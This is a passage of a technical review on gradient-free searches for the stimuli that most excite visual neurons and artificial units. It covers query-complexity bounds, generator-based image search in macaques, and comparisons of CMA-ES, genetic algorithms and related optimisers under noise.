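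*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) proves that for noisy convex problems, those with a single bowl-shaped valley, any method that uses only function values needs more evaluations as the number of dimensions, d, grows. To get within δ of the best value, a method with access to gradients needs on the order of 1/δ² steps. A method with only function values needs on the order of d/δ² if it can make two evaluations with the same random noise, and at least d²/δ² if every evaluation has fresh noise. With about d evaluations per step, it needs no more steps than a method with gradients, but each step then takes d times as much computation.

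An analyst can repeat the noise in a simulator by fixing its random seed, but can't do this with a neuron, so the harsher bound applies to the neuron. Going from 4,096 inputs to 150,528 multiplies the worst-case number of queries by 37 for the simulator and by about 1,350 for the neuron. This difference largely disappears for linear functions, where large perturbations do no harm. It matters when the analyst has to keep perturbations small to locate an optimum precisely, because the noise then hides the changes in response.

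The factor d remains even without noise. Zhang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, proved that any randomised method using exact values needs, up to logarithmic factors, d times as many queries as earlier lower bounds implied. However, all these bounds apply to the hardest function in a broad class, and a neuron or an artificial unit may be much easier.

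### When only a few directions matter

The main reply to the dimension argument is that a problem can have many inputs and still be simple. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which every feature appears twice. This model has twice as many weights as the one without duplicates, but an evolution strategy solves it in exactly the same way if we halve the perturbation size and the learning rate.

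When a unit depends on only a few directions, errors in the estimated direction do less harm, because moving along a direction that the unit ignores does not lower its response. The estimate itself is no more accurate. A linear unit depends on a single direction, and its cosine still falls from 0.65 to 0.14 between the two image sizes.

In the analysis by Dailey and colleagues, a step that moves a distance α along the gradient also moves about α√((d − 1)/N) in other directions. Near a peak, this sideways movement lowers the response by about α² tr(Q)/(2N), where tr(Q) is the total downward curvature over all directions. If the response curves in only 20 directions, this reduction depends on the curvature in those directions, not on d.

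The most striking evidence comes from language models, though these experiments search over a network's weights rather than its inputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 66 billion parameters with a method called MeZO. It perturbs all the weights in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, runs the model once after each perturbation, and uses the two results to update the weights. On a 13-billion-parameter model, the best of three MeZO variants came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks, using a twelfth of the memory. On one of the other four tasks, it was 14 points worse.

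The worst-case theory predicts a slowdown of the order of the number of parameters, here 13 billion, but MeZO ran for only 32 times as many steps as ordinary fine-tuning (20,000 against 625). Malladi and colleagues explain this gap with the *effective rank* r, the sum of the loss function's curvatures divided by the largest one. They prove that the slowdown is of order r/N if r stays small near the current weights. Measuring r in a large model would have taken too much computation, so its smallness remains an assumption. It is consistent with their finding that training only a small set of added parameters was not much faster than training all of them.

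*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) fine-tuned models with billions of parameters using only 30 perturbations per step, and *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites evidence that a few directions account for most of the improvement in fine-tuning. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) trace much of the disagreement about how many perturbations are needed to coarse scores rather than to dimension. If answers count only as right or wrong, two perturbed models often get the same score, so comparing them is uninformative. Comparing two stimuli is uninformative for the same reason if neither produces a spike.

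Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, again with 30 perturbations per step. For much of the run, all 30 perturbed models did worse than the current one, yet the current model kept improving. The perturbations were large enough to worsen the model in every direction, but they worsened it less in good directions, so the weighted average still pointed towards improvement. Smaller perturbations sometimes produced better models directly but led to slower progress. Following only the best of the 30 also slowed progress. A neuroscientist should therefore not stop a search just because none of the new images beats the current one.

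They calculated that each step moved the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues from the same geometry, in which random directions are nearly perpendicular to any useful one, that direct evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable at this scale. It instead searches a small space built from known descent directions. The two papers disagree about how much harm the irrelevant movement does. The successful fine-tuning runs suggest that it often does little. That may be because the model has already been trained. MeZO worked only when a prompt made the task resemble the original training, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training a language model from scratch needs large numbers of perturbations.

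A unit in a visual system may well depend on few directions too, and if so, a climb through pixel space will raise its response. But movement in the irrelevant directions adds noise to the final image, which matters because an analyst looks at the image, whereas nobody looks at fine-tuned weights. Taking many small steps does not remove this noise. For a linear unit, 100 steps of 30 queries end in the same direction as one average over 3,000 queries, with a cosine of 0.14 for the colour image.

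The noise also uses up some of the limited contrast a screen can supply. At a fixed total contrast, a linear unit's response, measured from its baseline, is proportional to the cosine, so the image found after 3,000 noiseless queries would produce only 14% of the maximum. If the analyst searched over 4,096 numbers, and the best image lay within that smaller space, the same number of queries would reach 65%.

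## Setting up the search and choosing the stimuli it may show

A search needs fewer queries when it has fewer numbers to optimise, so neuroscientists often search over the inputs of a *generator*, a trained network that turns a short list of numbers, the *latent code*, into an image. The optimiser then proposes codes instead of pixels. This makes the search practical but limits it to images the generator can produce.

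### The search, step by step

The analyst first picks a unit and reduces its response to one number, the *score*. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, counted spikes from 70 to 200 ms and subtracted the background rate. The score can also be an average over many units. When they used the mean response of a whole electrode array as the score in three monkeys, 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites ended up responding more strongly. For a language model behind a commercial interface, the score could be the probability of a particular word or, if the interface returns only text, the share of repeated answers that contain the word.

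For a visual neuron, the analyst also has to locate the receptive field and place the images over it. The search then starts from a batch of 20 to 40 codes, often random ones. The choice of starting codes has little effect on the final score. When Xiao and Kreiman repeated searches on artificial units from ten random starting batches, the standard deviation of the final response was less than 10%, although the images differed.

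The program shows each batch in random order, mixed with reference images that stay the same throughout. Recordings drift over hours because electrodes move and neurons adapt. If responses to the new images and the reference images both rise by 20%, the search has probably made no progress. More often, responses to the reference images fall. In Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, the median drop over a session was 2 to 7 spikes per second, depending on the monkey and brain area, so the raw scores slightly understated the searches' progress.

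The optimiser then uses the scores to propose the next batch. Experimenters usually show each image once per batch, so noise affects the ranking. If 40 images were all equally good, the highest single score would still be about 2.2 standard deviations of the noise above the average. To find out how strong the winning image really is, the analyst has to show it several more times after the search.

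The search stops when the score levels off, or earlier if the monkey will no longer look at the screen. A plateau may mean that the search has reached a peak or that noise hides further progress. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used a test that can distinguish the two. After a search, they moved the code away from its final value along 10 to 20 directions and measured the response at several points on each. At a peak, the response should fall on both sides, giving a bell-shaped curve. Many steady slopes mean that the search stopped too early. Among directions that affected the response, 52% gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a steady slope after searches that had raised firing strongly. After weaker searches, the figures were 25% and 36%.

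### From patterns of light to generated images

Researchers have run loops of this kind for half a century. Harth and Tzanakou's ALOPEX (1974) used a visual cell's responses to adjust a pattern of light, and Földiák (2001) optimised stimuli for neurons in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images. Charles Connor's group later studied V4, an intermediate area, and inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the object-recognition pathway. Ponce and colleagues credit the group with pioneering the use of genetic algorithms in these areas. A genetic algorithm breeds new stimuli from the highest-scoring ones.

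In a 2008 experiment, Connor's group described shapes by parameters such as three-dimensional curvature and orientation. Such parameters make the result easy to state, but they limit the search to the shapes they can describe. If an image from a generator drives the neuron more strongly than the best parametric shape, the parameters are too restrictive.

Ponce and colleagues combined a genetic algorithm with an existing image generator. The generator, trained on more than a million photographs, turns 4,096 numbers into a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels. They recorded from inferotemporal cortex in six macaques while the animals looked at a fixed spot. Each search began with 40 grey textures. In every generation, the program showed 40 generated images and 40 reference images once each. Each image appeared for 100 ms, followed by a blank screen for 100 to 200 ms.

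The ten highest-scoring codes passed unchanged into the next generation and were scored again, so one lucky response could not keep a poor image in the population for long. The algorithm made the other 30 codes by combining pairs, with high-scoring codes more likely to become parents. Each new code took about three quarters of its numbers from one parent and the rest from the other, and each number had a 25% chance of a random change. A search ran for up to 250 generations over one to three hours, with up to 10,000 queries using generated images and as many using reference images.

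The response to the generated images changed significantly in 45 of 46 searches, with an average increase of 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. Responses to the natural reference images mostly stayed stable or fell slightly, so drift does not explain the increase. The strongest response to a generated image was significantly higher than the strongest response to a reference image in 24 of the 46 searches and significantly lower in one, with no significant difference in the other 21.

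For one neuron, three independent searches all produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Two days after one of these searches, Ponce and colleagues showed the neuron 2,550 natural images, and five of the ten most effective showed the head and torso of a monkey. A search at another recording site produced an image resembling an animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown. Photographs of that worker drove the site slightly better than the generated images did, by four spikes per second. The searches started from textures, but in both cases they produced features similar to those in the effective photographs.

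They also tested the method in V1, where they could check its results. V1 neurons respond to edges of a particular orientation, which an experimenter can measure separately with striped patterns. In six searches, the orientations in the part of the image covering the receptive field had a mean correlation of 0.59 with the neuron's measured preferences, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

Artificial units allow a harder comparison, because an analyst can show them every photograph in a large collection. In an example from Xiao and Kreiman, a classifier's output unit for goldfish gave a response of 30.7 to the best of 10,000 random photographs and 40.6 to the best of 1.4 million. A search with 10,000 queries reached 72.4.

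A preferred stimulus is more informative if it also predicts responses to other images. After several searches in each of three monkeys, Ponce and colleagues used one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, to find photographs that were most, moderately and least similar to the final image. The most similar photographs produced the strongest responses of the three groups, but the generated images produced even stronger responses. The generator had learned to produce images from the same layer, and Ponce and colleagues do not claim that this layer is the best model of these neurons.

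The ranking of images by an inferotemporal neuron's response tends to stay the same when the images move, rotate or change size. In two monkeys, this ranking was less stable for generated images than for natural ones. A neuron's measured tolerance to these changes therefore depends partly on how close the test images are to its preferred stimulus.

### Searching codes instead of pixels

The search maximises the response f(G(z)) over the code z, where G is the generator. The code has 4,096 numbers, while a 256 × 256 image in three colours has 196,608, or 48 times as many. The effective reduction may be larger, because Wang and Ponce report that about 500 directions in the code account for nearly all the variation in this generator's images. If the response were linear in the code, 3,000 noiseless queries would give a gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.65 for 4,096 directions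 and 0.93 for 500. Real responses are not linear, but the comparison shows how much the search depends on the generator.

The generator is itself a differentiable network, but the gradient of the unit's response with respect to the code is still unavailable. By the chain rule, that gradient is the derivative of the generator multiplied by the input gradient of the unit, and the input gradient is unknown. Ponce and colleagues did use the generator's own derivatives to choose starting points, backpropagating through it to find codes that approximately reproduced the textures they wanted to start from.

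Unlike unconstrained ascent on pixels, a generator trained on photographs also keeps the images recognisable, with contours, surfaces and colours that an analyst can describe. Ponce and colleagues argue that it makes sense to search among such images because the brain learned from the natural world too. Restricting the search in this way imposes a statistical prior, which is an assumption about which answers are plausible, made before seeing the data.

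The search can return only images that the generator can make. Ponce and colleagues tested this limit in two stages, which an analyst can also do before recording anything. They first chose varied targets, including a Monet painting, a photograph of Neptune and a monkey's face, and used the generator's derivatives or the classifier's internal activity to look for codes that reproduced them. They then built dummy neurons that responded more strongly as an image came closer to a target, and ran the genetic algorithm on those. If the first stage fails, the generator may be unable to make the target, whereas if only the second fails, the generator can make it but the genetic algorithm cannot find it. Both stages approximately reproduced the targets shown.

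The generator does not suit every unit. Xiao and Kreiman tested units in six image classifiers trained on the same photographs. The search reliably beat the best of 10,000 random photographs in all tested layers except the earliest ones in two of the classifiers. They also found that generators trained to reverse different layers of AlexNet often worked about equally well, as did one trained on photographs of places instead of objects. These generators all belong to the same family, so swapping one for another is only a weak test of the assumptions they share.

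Generators also add artefacts to the images. Some of the images that Ponce and colleagues produced contained a patch of the same shape just right of centre. The patch also appeared in simulated searches, so they recognised it as a fault of the generator. Without those simulations, someone could have mistaken it for a feature that drives the neurons.

### Separating the unit's contribution from the generator's

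A generator can also bias general properties such as colour, detail or the number of objects, which is harder to notice than a repeated patch. Rose and colleagues developed controls for this. They ran 252 searches in two monkeys with the same generator and CMA-ES, covering V4, inferotemporal cortex and the border between V1 and its neighbour V2. The final images excited the recording site more than the first batch did in 71% to 97% of searches, depending on the area and the monkey. They excited it more than reference images already chosen for that purpose in 89% to 97% of searches at the V1/V2 border, but in only 55% to 61% in inferotemporal cortex.

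They then measured the complexity of the final images as the fraction of an image's frequency components needed to reconstruct it, which is low for a plain image and high for a cluttered one. The starting textures had a median of 0.033 and the final images about 0.16. This increase may come from the generator rather than from the neurons preferring complicated images, because the search moves through the generator's codes, and most of those codes might produce complicated images anyway.

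One control shuffled the numbers within each final code. The other ran searches towards random target codes, with no neuron involved. Median image complexity was about 0.225 for the shuffled codes and about 0.20 for the random searches. The neurons therefore made the images less complex than the generator would have made them on its own, the opposite of what the comparison with the starting textures suggests. The controls need no extra recording time, because the analyst only has to generate images and measure them.

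The same controls weaken another of their findings. Rose and colleagues let the monkeys look freely at photographs of scenes, then cut out the patches the monkeys looked at first. The final images resembled these patches more than they resembled patches chosen regardless of where the monkeys looked. Rose and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the neurons encode features that matter for behaviour.

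| | Similarity to viewed patches | Similarity to patches not viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Final images, monkey A | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled codes, monkey A | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Final images, monkey B | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Shuffled codes, monkey B | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The advantage for viewed patches is 0.05 for both the shuffled codes and the final images. Searching with a neuron made the images more like both kinds of patch by about the same amount. On these figures, the searches found features that are common in natural scenes, but there is only weak evidence that these features are especially common where monkeys look.

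### Testing the same neuron with two generators

Shuffling shows which properties are typical of one generator, but not what a search with a different generator would have found. Wang and Ponce tested this by running searches with two generators on the same site at the same time. The first, the 4,096-number generator from the earlier experiments, produces images that look like textures and loose arrangements of parts. The second, BigGAN, turns 256 numbers into a realistic picture of an object. Half of the numbers control the kind of object, and the other half control details such as its size and viewing angle.

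A generator that makes more realistic images can have a narrower range. BigGAN's pictures look much more like photographs than the texture generator's, but when Wang and Ponce tried to reproduce random photographs, the texture generator came much closer. BigGAN tended to produce object-like images whatever the target was.

The experimenters recorded 170 paired sessions in two macaques and kept 154 after removing unstable or short ones. Each session studied one site, usually containing several neurons. Both searches used CMA-ES with the same settings except for the size of the first steps, which the experimenters adjusted on artificial units. The program mixed images from the two searches at random, so any drift in the recording affected both. A search counted as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its level in the first two batches.

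| Area | Successful with texture generator | Successful with object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

Relying on a single generator can be misleading. In V1, someone who had used only BigGAN would have found no reliable improvement at sites where another generator succeeded every time. The count compares each search with its own starting point, and BigGAN's first images already produced stronger responses in all three areas, which left less room for improvement. But the final responses in V1 and V4 were also higher with the texture generator, so BigGAN's stronger initial responses do not explain the difference there. In inferotemporal cortex, the two generators reached similar final responses. In the 61 sessions where both searches succeeded under a slightly looser criterion, the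 average final response was 0.82 of each site's maximum with either generator.

These results also help explain why Rose and colleagues had less success in inferotemporal cortex. Neurons there respond to objects, but the object generator failed about as often as the texture generator, so the use of textures probably doesn't explain the difference. The two searches tended to succeed or fail together. Wang and Ponce suggest that this reflects differences between sites in responsiveness or signal quality, which changing the generator would not fix.

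The result does not show that V1 prefers textures as such, because the two generators also differ in architecture, training and number of inputs, and Wang and Ponce did not test these differences separately. The texture generator could be easier to steer. Wang and Ponce reply that it should then have outperformed the other generator in every area, which it did not. Ease of steering therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but it could still account for part of the gap in V1 and V4.

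In artificial image classifiers, by contrast, the texture generator drew higher responses from units in every layer tested, including the final classification layer. This held when Wang and Ponce used either evolutionary search or gradient ascent, so a poor optimiser was not the cause. The gap narrowed in the deepest layers. An artificial network is therefore an unreliable guide to which generator suits a brain, though an analyst can still use one to debug a search and choose its step size.

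The choice of score also affects which generator looks better. In inferotemporal cortex, the texture images produced stronger responses from 50 to 90 ms after the image appeared, and the object images did so from 110 ms onwards. The two generators tied because Wang and Ponce averaged responses over 50 to 200 ms. With an earlier or later window, one might have scored higher.

### What two different images have in common

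The final images from the two generators usually looked quite different overall. For one site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like animal on grass. Both images had a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the second, and they drove the site about equally well. For another site, one search produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and the other produced a jumble of colours with a similar orange-red feature in the same place. An analyst who used only BigGAN might have described the first site as a bird detector.

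Wang and Ponce conclude that most of these sites respond to local features that can occur in many objects. Maps of the image regions that best predicted firing were more similar for two searches at the same site than for searches at different sites. The whole images were also more alike, but only slightly. On a similarity measure based on a classifier's internal activity, same-site pairs averaged 0.414 and different-site pairs 0.397, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 in both groups. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a random same-site pair is more alike than a random different-site pair only about 56% of the time. This does not contradict the local explanation, because comparing whole images dilutes a small shared feature. But it means that a resemblance between two images, judged by eye, is weak evidence on its own.

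An analyst should therefore run at least two generators of different kinds and treat only what their results share as evidence about the unit. Anything that appears with just one generator, such as the grass or the rest of the bird, may have come from that generator. This comparison works only if both searches raised the unit's response. If one failed to, as BigGAN did in V1, the analyst needs a third source of stimuli, such as parametric shapes.

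Features that appear in both generators' images can also come from the generators' shared training data rather than from the unit. Both generators were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that mostly show objects, so both may tend to produce the same common features. Comparing images from different units, as Wang and Ponce did, helps to detect this, because a feature that appears for every unit probably comes from the generators. The analyst can then show the suspected feature alone, and the full image without it, to measure whether it affects the unit's response. Using both generators doubles the number of queries if each search keeps its full length, but this is better than running one generator twice, because a repeat reproduces the same bias.

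When choosing which generators to pair, Wang and Ponce recommend considering not only realism but also the number of inputs, how well each generator's typical images match what experimenters already know about the neurons, and how smoothly the image changes with the code. Smoothness matters because the optimiser relies on similar codes getting similar scores. They suggest trying diffusion models, which now produce many of the most realistic generated images, but note that these work differently and bring new difficulties for this kind of experiment.

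### Generators for text and sound

For text, the closest equivalent to an image generator is a language model, which can keep the search within fluent text. Cardoso and colleagues tested a gradient-free search that works this way. A language model has the same limitation as an image generator, because it would rarely propose a misspelling such as "exmaple", which Thompson and colleagues found using gradients.

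That method has no continuous code, so an analyst cannot apply an optimiser such as CMA-ES to it directly. A closer match would be a network trained to compress sentences into short codes and reconstruct them, with the search running over the codes. The rule about two generators also applies, so an analyst could run one search with a model trained on ordinary prose and another with a model trained on computer code, and see which text features appear in both.

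For sound, the generator would turn a code into a waveform or a spectrogram, which shows how much energy each frequency has over time. Its training data would matter as much as for images, because a generator trained only on speech might never produce the birdsong or rustling that a neuron responds to most. Sounds also take longer to present. Playing 10,000 one-second sounds without pauses takes about 2.8 hours, four times as long as showing 10,000 images at four per second.

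Ponce and colleagues argue that their approach could work for any type of stimulus that a generative network can produce. According to Medical Xpress (2019), the team expects it to extend to auditory neurons and to neurons in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. Their experiments were all visual, so this remains a prediction. The extension is most straightforward for auditory neurons, because the experimenter controls the sound. The responses of neurons in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex may also depend on what the animal remembers or is trying to do, and a search that varies only images or sounds cannot directly control either.

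## Choosing the optimiser and measuring it against gradient ascent

After choosing a generator and a score, the analyst has to choose an optimiser. Neuroscientists mostly use genetic algorithms or CMA-ES. They usually compare these optimisers on artificial units first, because they can repeat a search thousands of times and know the unit's exact response to every image.

### How a genetic algorithm works

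Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, describe a genetic algorithm in which the chance of choosing code i as a parent is proportional to

exp(s · yᵢ / SD(y))

Here yᵢ is the code's score, SD(y) is the standard deviation of the scores in the batch, and s sets how strongly the algorithm favours high scores. At the default s = 2, an image that scores one standard deviation above another is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to become a parent.

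As in the searches by Ponce and colleagues, each new code combines two parents. By default, each parent supplies half of the new code's numbers, and half of the numbers then mutate. Xiao and Kreiman varied the settings one at a time on 40 noiseless units and found that most values worked about equally well. The split between the parents mattered little, so combining codes is not essential, but the search did badly without selection or without mutation.

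The exponential makes this rule sensitive to responses that are high by chance. At s = 2, an image that scores three standard deviations above the average is about 400 times as likely to become a parent as an average image, even if noise produced the whole difference. An analyst with a noisy unit can lower s. Ponce and colleagues instead showed the ten best images again in the next generation.

### How CMA-ES works

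CMA-ES stores a bell-shaped distribution over codes and draws each generation from it, without carrying over individual codes from the previous one. The distribution has a centre m, an overall spread σ (the *step size*) and a *covariance matrix* C, which lets the spread be wider in some directions than in others. C starts as the identity matrix, so the spread is initially the same in every direction.

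Each candidate code is

zᵢ = m + σyᵢ

where yᵢ is a random draw with mean zero and covariance C. After querying the unit with every candidate, the algorithm ranks them by score and moves the centre towards the better ones:

m ← m + σ Σ wᵢy₍ᵢ₎

Here y₍ᵢ₎ belongs to the candidate ranked i-th, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. With a batch of 40 and a common choice of weights, the best candidate gets 17% of the weight, the tenth gets 4% and the bottom 20 get none. This step is a version of the random-direction gradient estimate that uses ranks instead of scores, so a response that is high by chance can move a candidate to the top of the ranking, but the candidate can't get more than 17% of the weight, however large the response is.

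To adjust the step size, the algorithm keeps a running sum of its recent steps, p, in which older steps gradually fade. As *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) explains, steps that cancel out suggest that the step size is too large, and steps that keep going the same way suggest that it is too small. With χ for the length that p would have on average if the steps were random, the update is

σ ← σ exp[κ(|p|/χ − 1)]

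where κ is a constant that keeps the changes gradual.

The covariance update makes the distribution wider in directions that have recently led to higher scores. *CMA-ES with Two-Point Step-Size Adaptation* (2008) writes it as

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ)C + c₁qqᵀ + c_μ Σ wᵢy₍ᵢ₎y₍ᵢ₎ᵀ

The vector q is a second running sum of steps, and c₁ and c_μ are learning rates. The middle term uses what successive generations have in common, and the last term uses the best candidates in the current batch. Suppose a code has only two numbers, C is the identity matrix, and only the last term is active, with c_μ = 0.1. If the single best candidate had y = (2, 0), the variance becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 in the first direction and 0.9 in the second, so the next batch explores more widely along the direction that just worked.

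### Comparing optimisers at 3,000 queries

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, tested 12 gradient-free optimisers on units from two image classifiers. Each search used the 4,096-number texture generator described above and had 3,000 queries, the upper end of the number of images they show a monkey in a session of 20 to 40 minutes. They scaled each unit's results so that 1 is the highest activation any search found for that unit.

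CMA-ES averaged 0.699. A variant that adapts only the diagonal of the covariance matrix reached 0.677, and none of the other ten exceeded 0.352. Random search, which draws unrelated codes and keeps the best, reached 0.139. Wang and Ponce added noise in two thirds of the conditions and recorded the noisy activations, so lucky responses inflated some of the scores. In the noiseless conditions alone, CMA-ES averaged 0.65 and random search 0.11, a gap about as wide.

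Wang and Ponce ran every optimiser with its default settings, so batch sizes differed. The two leading methods also ran for the most generations, and updating more often may explain some of their advantage. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for using CMA-ES than for ruling out a particular competitor.

A second benchmark compared CMA-ES with the genetic algorithm that Ponce and colleagues used in their monkey experiments. It covered 70 units in seven layers of AlexNet. Each search ran for 75 generations of 40 images, and the result was scored by the unit's noiseless response. CMA-ES scored about 66% higher overall, 96% higher without noise and 46% higher at the highest noise level.

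For the test in monkeys, Wang and Ponce chose Cholesky CMA-ES, a faster version that updates a factor of the covariance matrix directly instead of repeatedly decomposing the whole matrix. They ran it alongside the genetic algorithm in 14 experiments on two animals, mixing the images from both searches. In two experiments, neither search raised the firing rate significantly. In the other 12, the average firing rate in the final generation, as a fraction of the highest generation average from Cholesky CMA-ES in the same experiment, was 0.908 for Cholesky CMA-ES and 0.628 for the genetic algorithm. This lead of about 44% is close to the one for artificial units with strong noise.

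Two choices in the setup of the comparison favoured CMA-ES. Wang and Ponce tuned the initial step size of the Cholesky version but took the genetic algorithm's settings from the earlier experiments, which ran for up to 250 generations. They also stopped the searches in artificial networks after 3,000 queries. When Xiao and Kreiman ran their goldfish search with a genetic algorithm, the response was still rising at that point and levelled off only after about 6,000. The evidence clearly favours CMA-ES for a short session, but the gap might be smaller with three times as many queries.

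Computing time matters little in this choice because showing the images takes much longer. Showing 40 images to a monkey takes about ten seconds, while the original CMA-ES, the slowest optimiser, took about 1.3 seconds per generation, including generating the images and running the network. A whole search took 97 seconds with the original CMA-ES, 42 with the Cholesky version, 17 with the genetic algorithm and 7 with the diagonal version.

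### Why CMA-ES works with 4,096 numbers

CMA-ES hardly adapted the covariance matrix in Wang and Ponce's searches, although they had first suspected that this adaptation was why it did well. The learning rates for the matrix fall roughly with the square of the number of inputs, since a larger matrix has more entries to estimate. With a batch of 40, the standard formulas replace about 14% of the matrix per generation for a code of ten numbers, but about 0.0001% for a code of 4,096, or less than 0.01% over 75 generations.

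At the end of a search with the original CMA-ES, the variance in the widest direction was only 0.27% larger than in the narrowest. For the Cholesky version, the difference was 0.02%. Both were in effect sampling from a spherical distribution and changing only its centre and size. The diagonal version has higher learning rates, and its variances differed by 12%. It did better than the others in AlexNet's early layers but often worse in the deepest ones. In the final layer without noise, it scored 0.600, compared with 0.703 for the Cholesky version. Wang and Ponce suggest that adapting the variance of each coordinate separately suits units in early layers, which respond to changes in only a few directions.

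The way the search narrows turned out to be the useful part, and it depends on the generator. Lengthening a code, by multiplying all its numbers by the same factor, mostly raises the contrast of the image. The image's content depends on the code's direction, so the angle between two codes predicts how different their images look better than the distance between them does.

The codes also grow longer during the search. A random step in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the current code, so by Pythagoras's theorem each step adds to the squared length. A step of fixed size turns a long code through a smaller angle than a short one, so the search makes progressively finer changes to the image even if σ stays the same.

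Based on the reported figures, the angle between two candidates typically falls from 90° in the first generation to about 29° in the last. By then, the codes have a length of about 395 and σ has fallen from 3.0 to 2.31, so each candidate lies about 2.31 × √4,096 ≈ 148 from the centre. If σ had stayed at 3.0, the angle at that code length would still have been about 36°, so most of the narrowing comes from the longer codes.

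To test this explanation, Wang and Ponce built an optimiser called SphereCMA. It has no covariance matrix, keeps all codes at a length of 300 and shrinks the angle between candidates on a fixed schedule. Averaged over all conditions, it scored about 7% higher than Cholesky CMA-ES, so the search doesn't need covariance adaptation. However, they had tuned the schedule, and the advantage appeared only without noise. They also advise against fixing the code length for generators such as BigGAN, where a longer code changes the image's content as well as its contrast.

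Searches driven by noise help separate the unit's influence from the optimiser's. When Wang and Ponce replaced the responses with random numbers, the codes still grew to a length of about 391. Contrast therefore rises whether or not it raises the unit's response. Because visual units usually respond more to higher contrast, this could explain some of the lead over the genetic algorithm. An analyst can check by matching the contrast of the final images from both searches and showing them again.

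The noise searches also traced smooth curves through code space, much like real searches, so a smooth path is not evidence that the unit guided the search. But real searches did move further along the directions that visibly change the image. In the monkey experiments, the correlation between the distance moved along a direction and the amount of visible change was 0.32, compared with about 0.2 for noise.

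### What noise costs

Wang and Ponce simulated noise with a standard deviation of 20% or 50% of the unit's response. If a neuron's spike counts followed a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, these levels would correspond to means of 25 and 4 spikes per presentation. The table gives average scores for an early AlexNet layer (conv2) and the final layer (fc8), where a score of 1 is the highest noiseless activation found for the unit.

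| Layer and noise | Genetic algorithm | Cholesky CMA-ES | SphereCMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2, none | 0.525 | 0.838 | 0.901 |
| conv2, 20% | 0.473 | 0.654 | 0.659 |
| conv2, 50% | 0.406 | 0.565 | 0.548 |
| fc8, none | 0.308 | 0.703 | 0.865 |
| fc8, 20% | 0.281 | 0.448 | 0.473 |
| fc8, 50% | 0.228 | 0.328 | 0.316 |

Under the strongest noise, Cholesky CMA-ES lost more than half of its score in fc8 and about a third in conv2. The genetic algorithm lost proportionally less in both layers, but its score was much lower without noise and remained lower at every noise level. Even moderate noise removed most of the difference between SphereCMA and Cholesky CMA-ES, so an analyst who studies neurons has little reason to prefer SphereCMA.

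Averaging repeated presentations reduces the noise but uses up queries. Reducing it from 50% to 20% takes about six presentations of each image, which leaves fewer than 500 different images out of 3,000 queries. When Xiao and Kreiman let their optimisers repeat images, only a finite-difference method benefited. The genetic algorithm and another method did better with new images.

Noise can also change which optimiser is best. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) compared the genetic algorithm with two methods that estimate a gradient from pairs of codes on opposite sides of a central one. The finite-difference method moves the centre along the estimated gradient. Natural evolution strategies (NES) also adapts the spread of the codes. Each method had 10,000 queries.

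Without noise, the genetic algorithm did better in the early and middle layers of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Both gradient estimators did better in the two deeper layers tested and in the output layer of a second network. When Xiao and Kreiman added Poisson noise, scaled so that a good photograph produced about 20 spikes, the finite-difference method did worse than the genetic algorithm in every layer and often failed to find a good image. NES did about as well as the genetic algorithm in the two output layers and worse in the other three.

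A likely reason is that a gradient estimate depends on differences between the responses to fairly similar images, and these differences are small compared with the noise. Xiao and Kreiman tuned the settings separately for noisy units, so the reversal is not just the result of applying settings tuned on noiseless responses to noisy ones.

The result seems to conflict with CMA-ES's 46% lead over a genetic algorithm under strong noise, since NES is an evolution strategy too. However, CMA-ES sets its step size differently, and Xiao and Kreiman gave their genetic algorithm more queries and tuned it for noisy units. Neither study ran CMA-ES against a tuned genetic algorithm with 10,000 queries, which would be the most useful comparison for a long recording session.

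Units in deep layers remain hard to optimise images for, even with that many queries. Without noise, the genetic algorithm drove the goldfish unit far beyond its response to the best photograph. With noise, when a good image produced 20 spikes, the algorithm's results for units in the same layer were no longer significantly better than the best of 10,000 random photographs. In the other layers tested, it beat every photograph for about half of the units, even when a good image produced only 5 spikes.

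### Searching a grid with a tensor train

*Fast gradient-free activation maximization for neurons in spiking neural networks* (Pospelov, Chertkov and colleagues, 2024) presents MANGO, a software framework that includes a different kind of optimiser. MANGO's generator takes a code of 128 numbers, each with 64 possible values. There are 64¹²⁸ possible codes, or about 10²³¹, too many to list.

The optimiser, PROTES, stores a probability for every point on the grid in a compressed form called a *tensor train*. There is a small matrix for each possible value of each number, and multiplying the 128 matrices that belong to a code gives its probability, up to a constant:

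P(i₁, …, i₁₂₈) ∝ G₁[i₁] G₂[i₂] … G₁₂₈[i₁₂₈]

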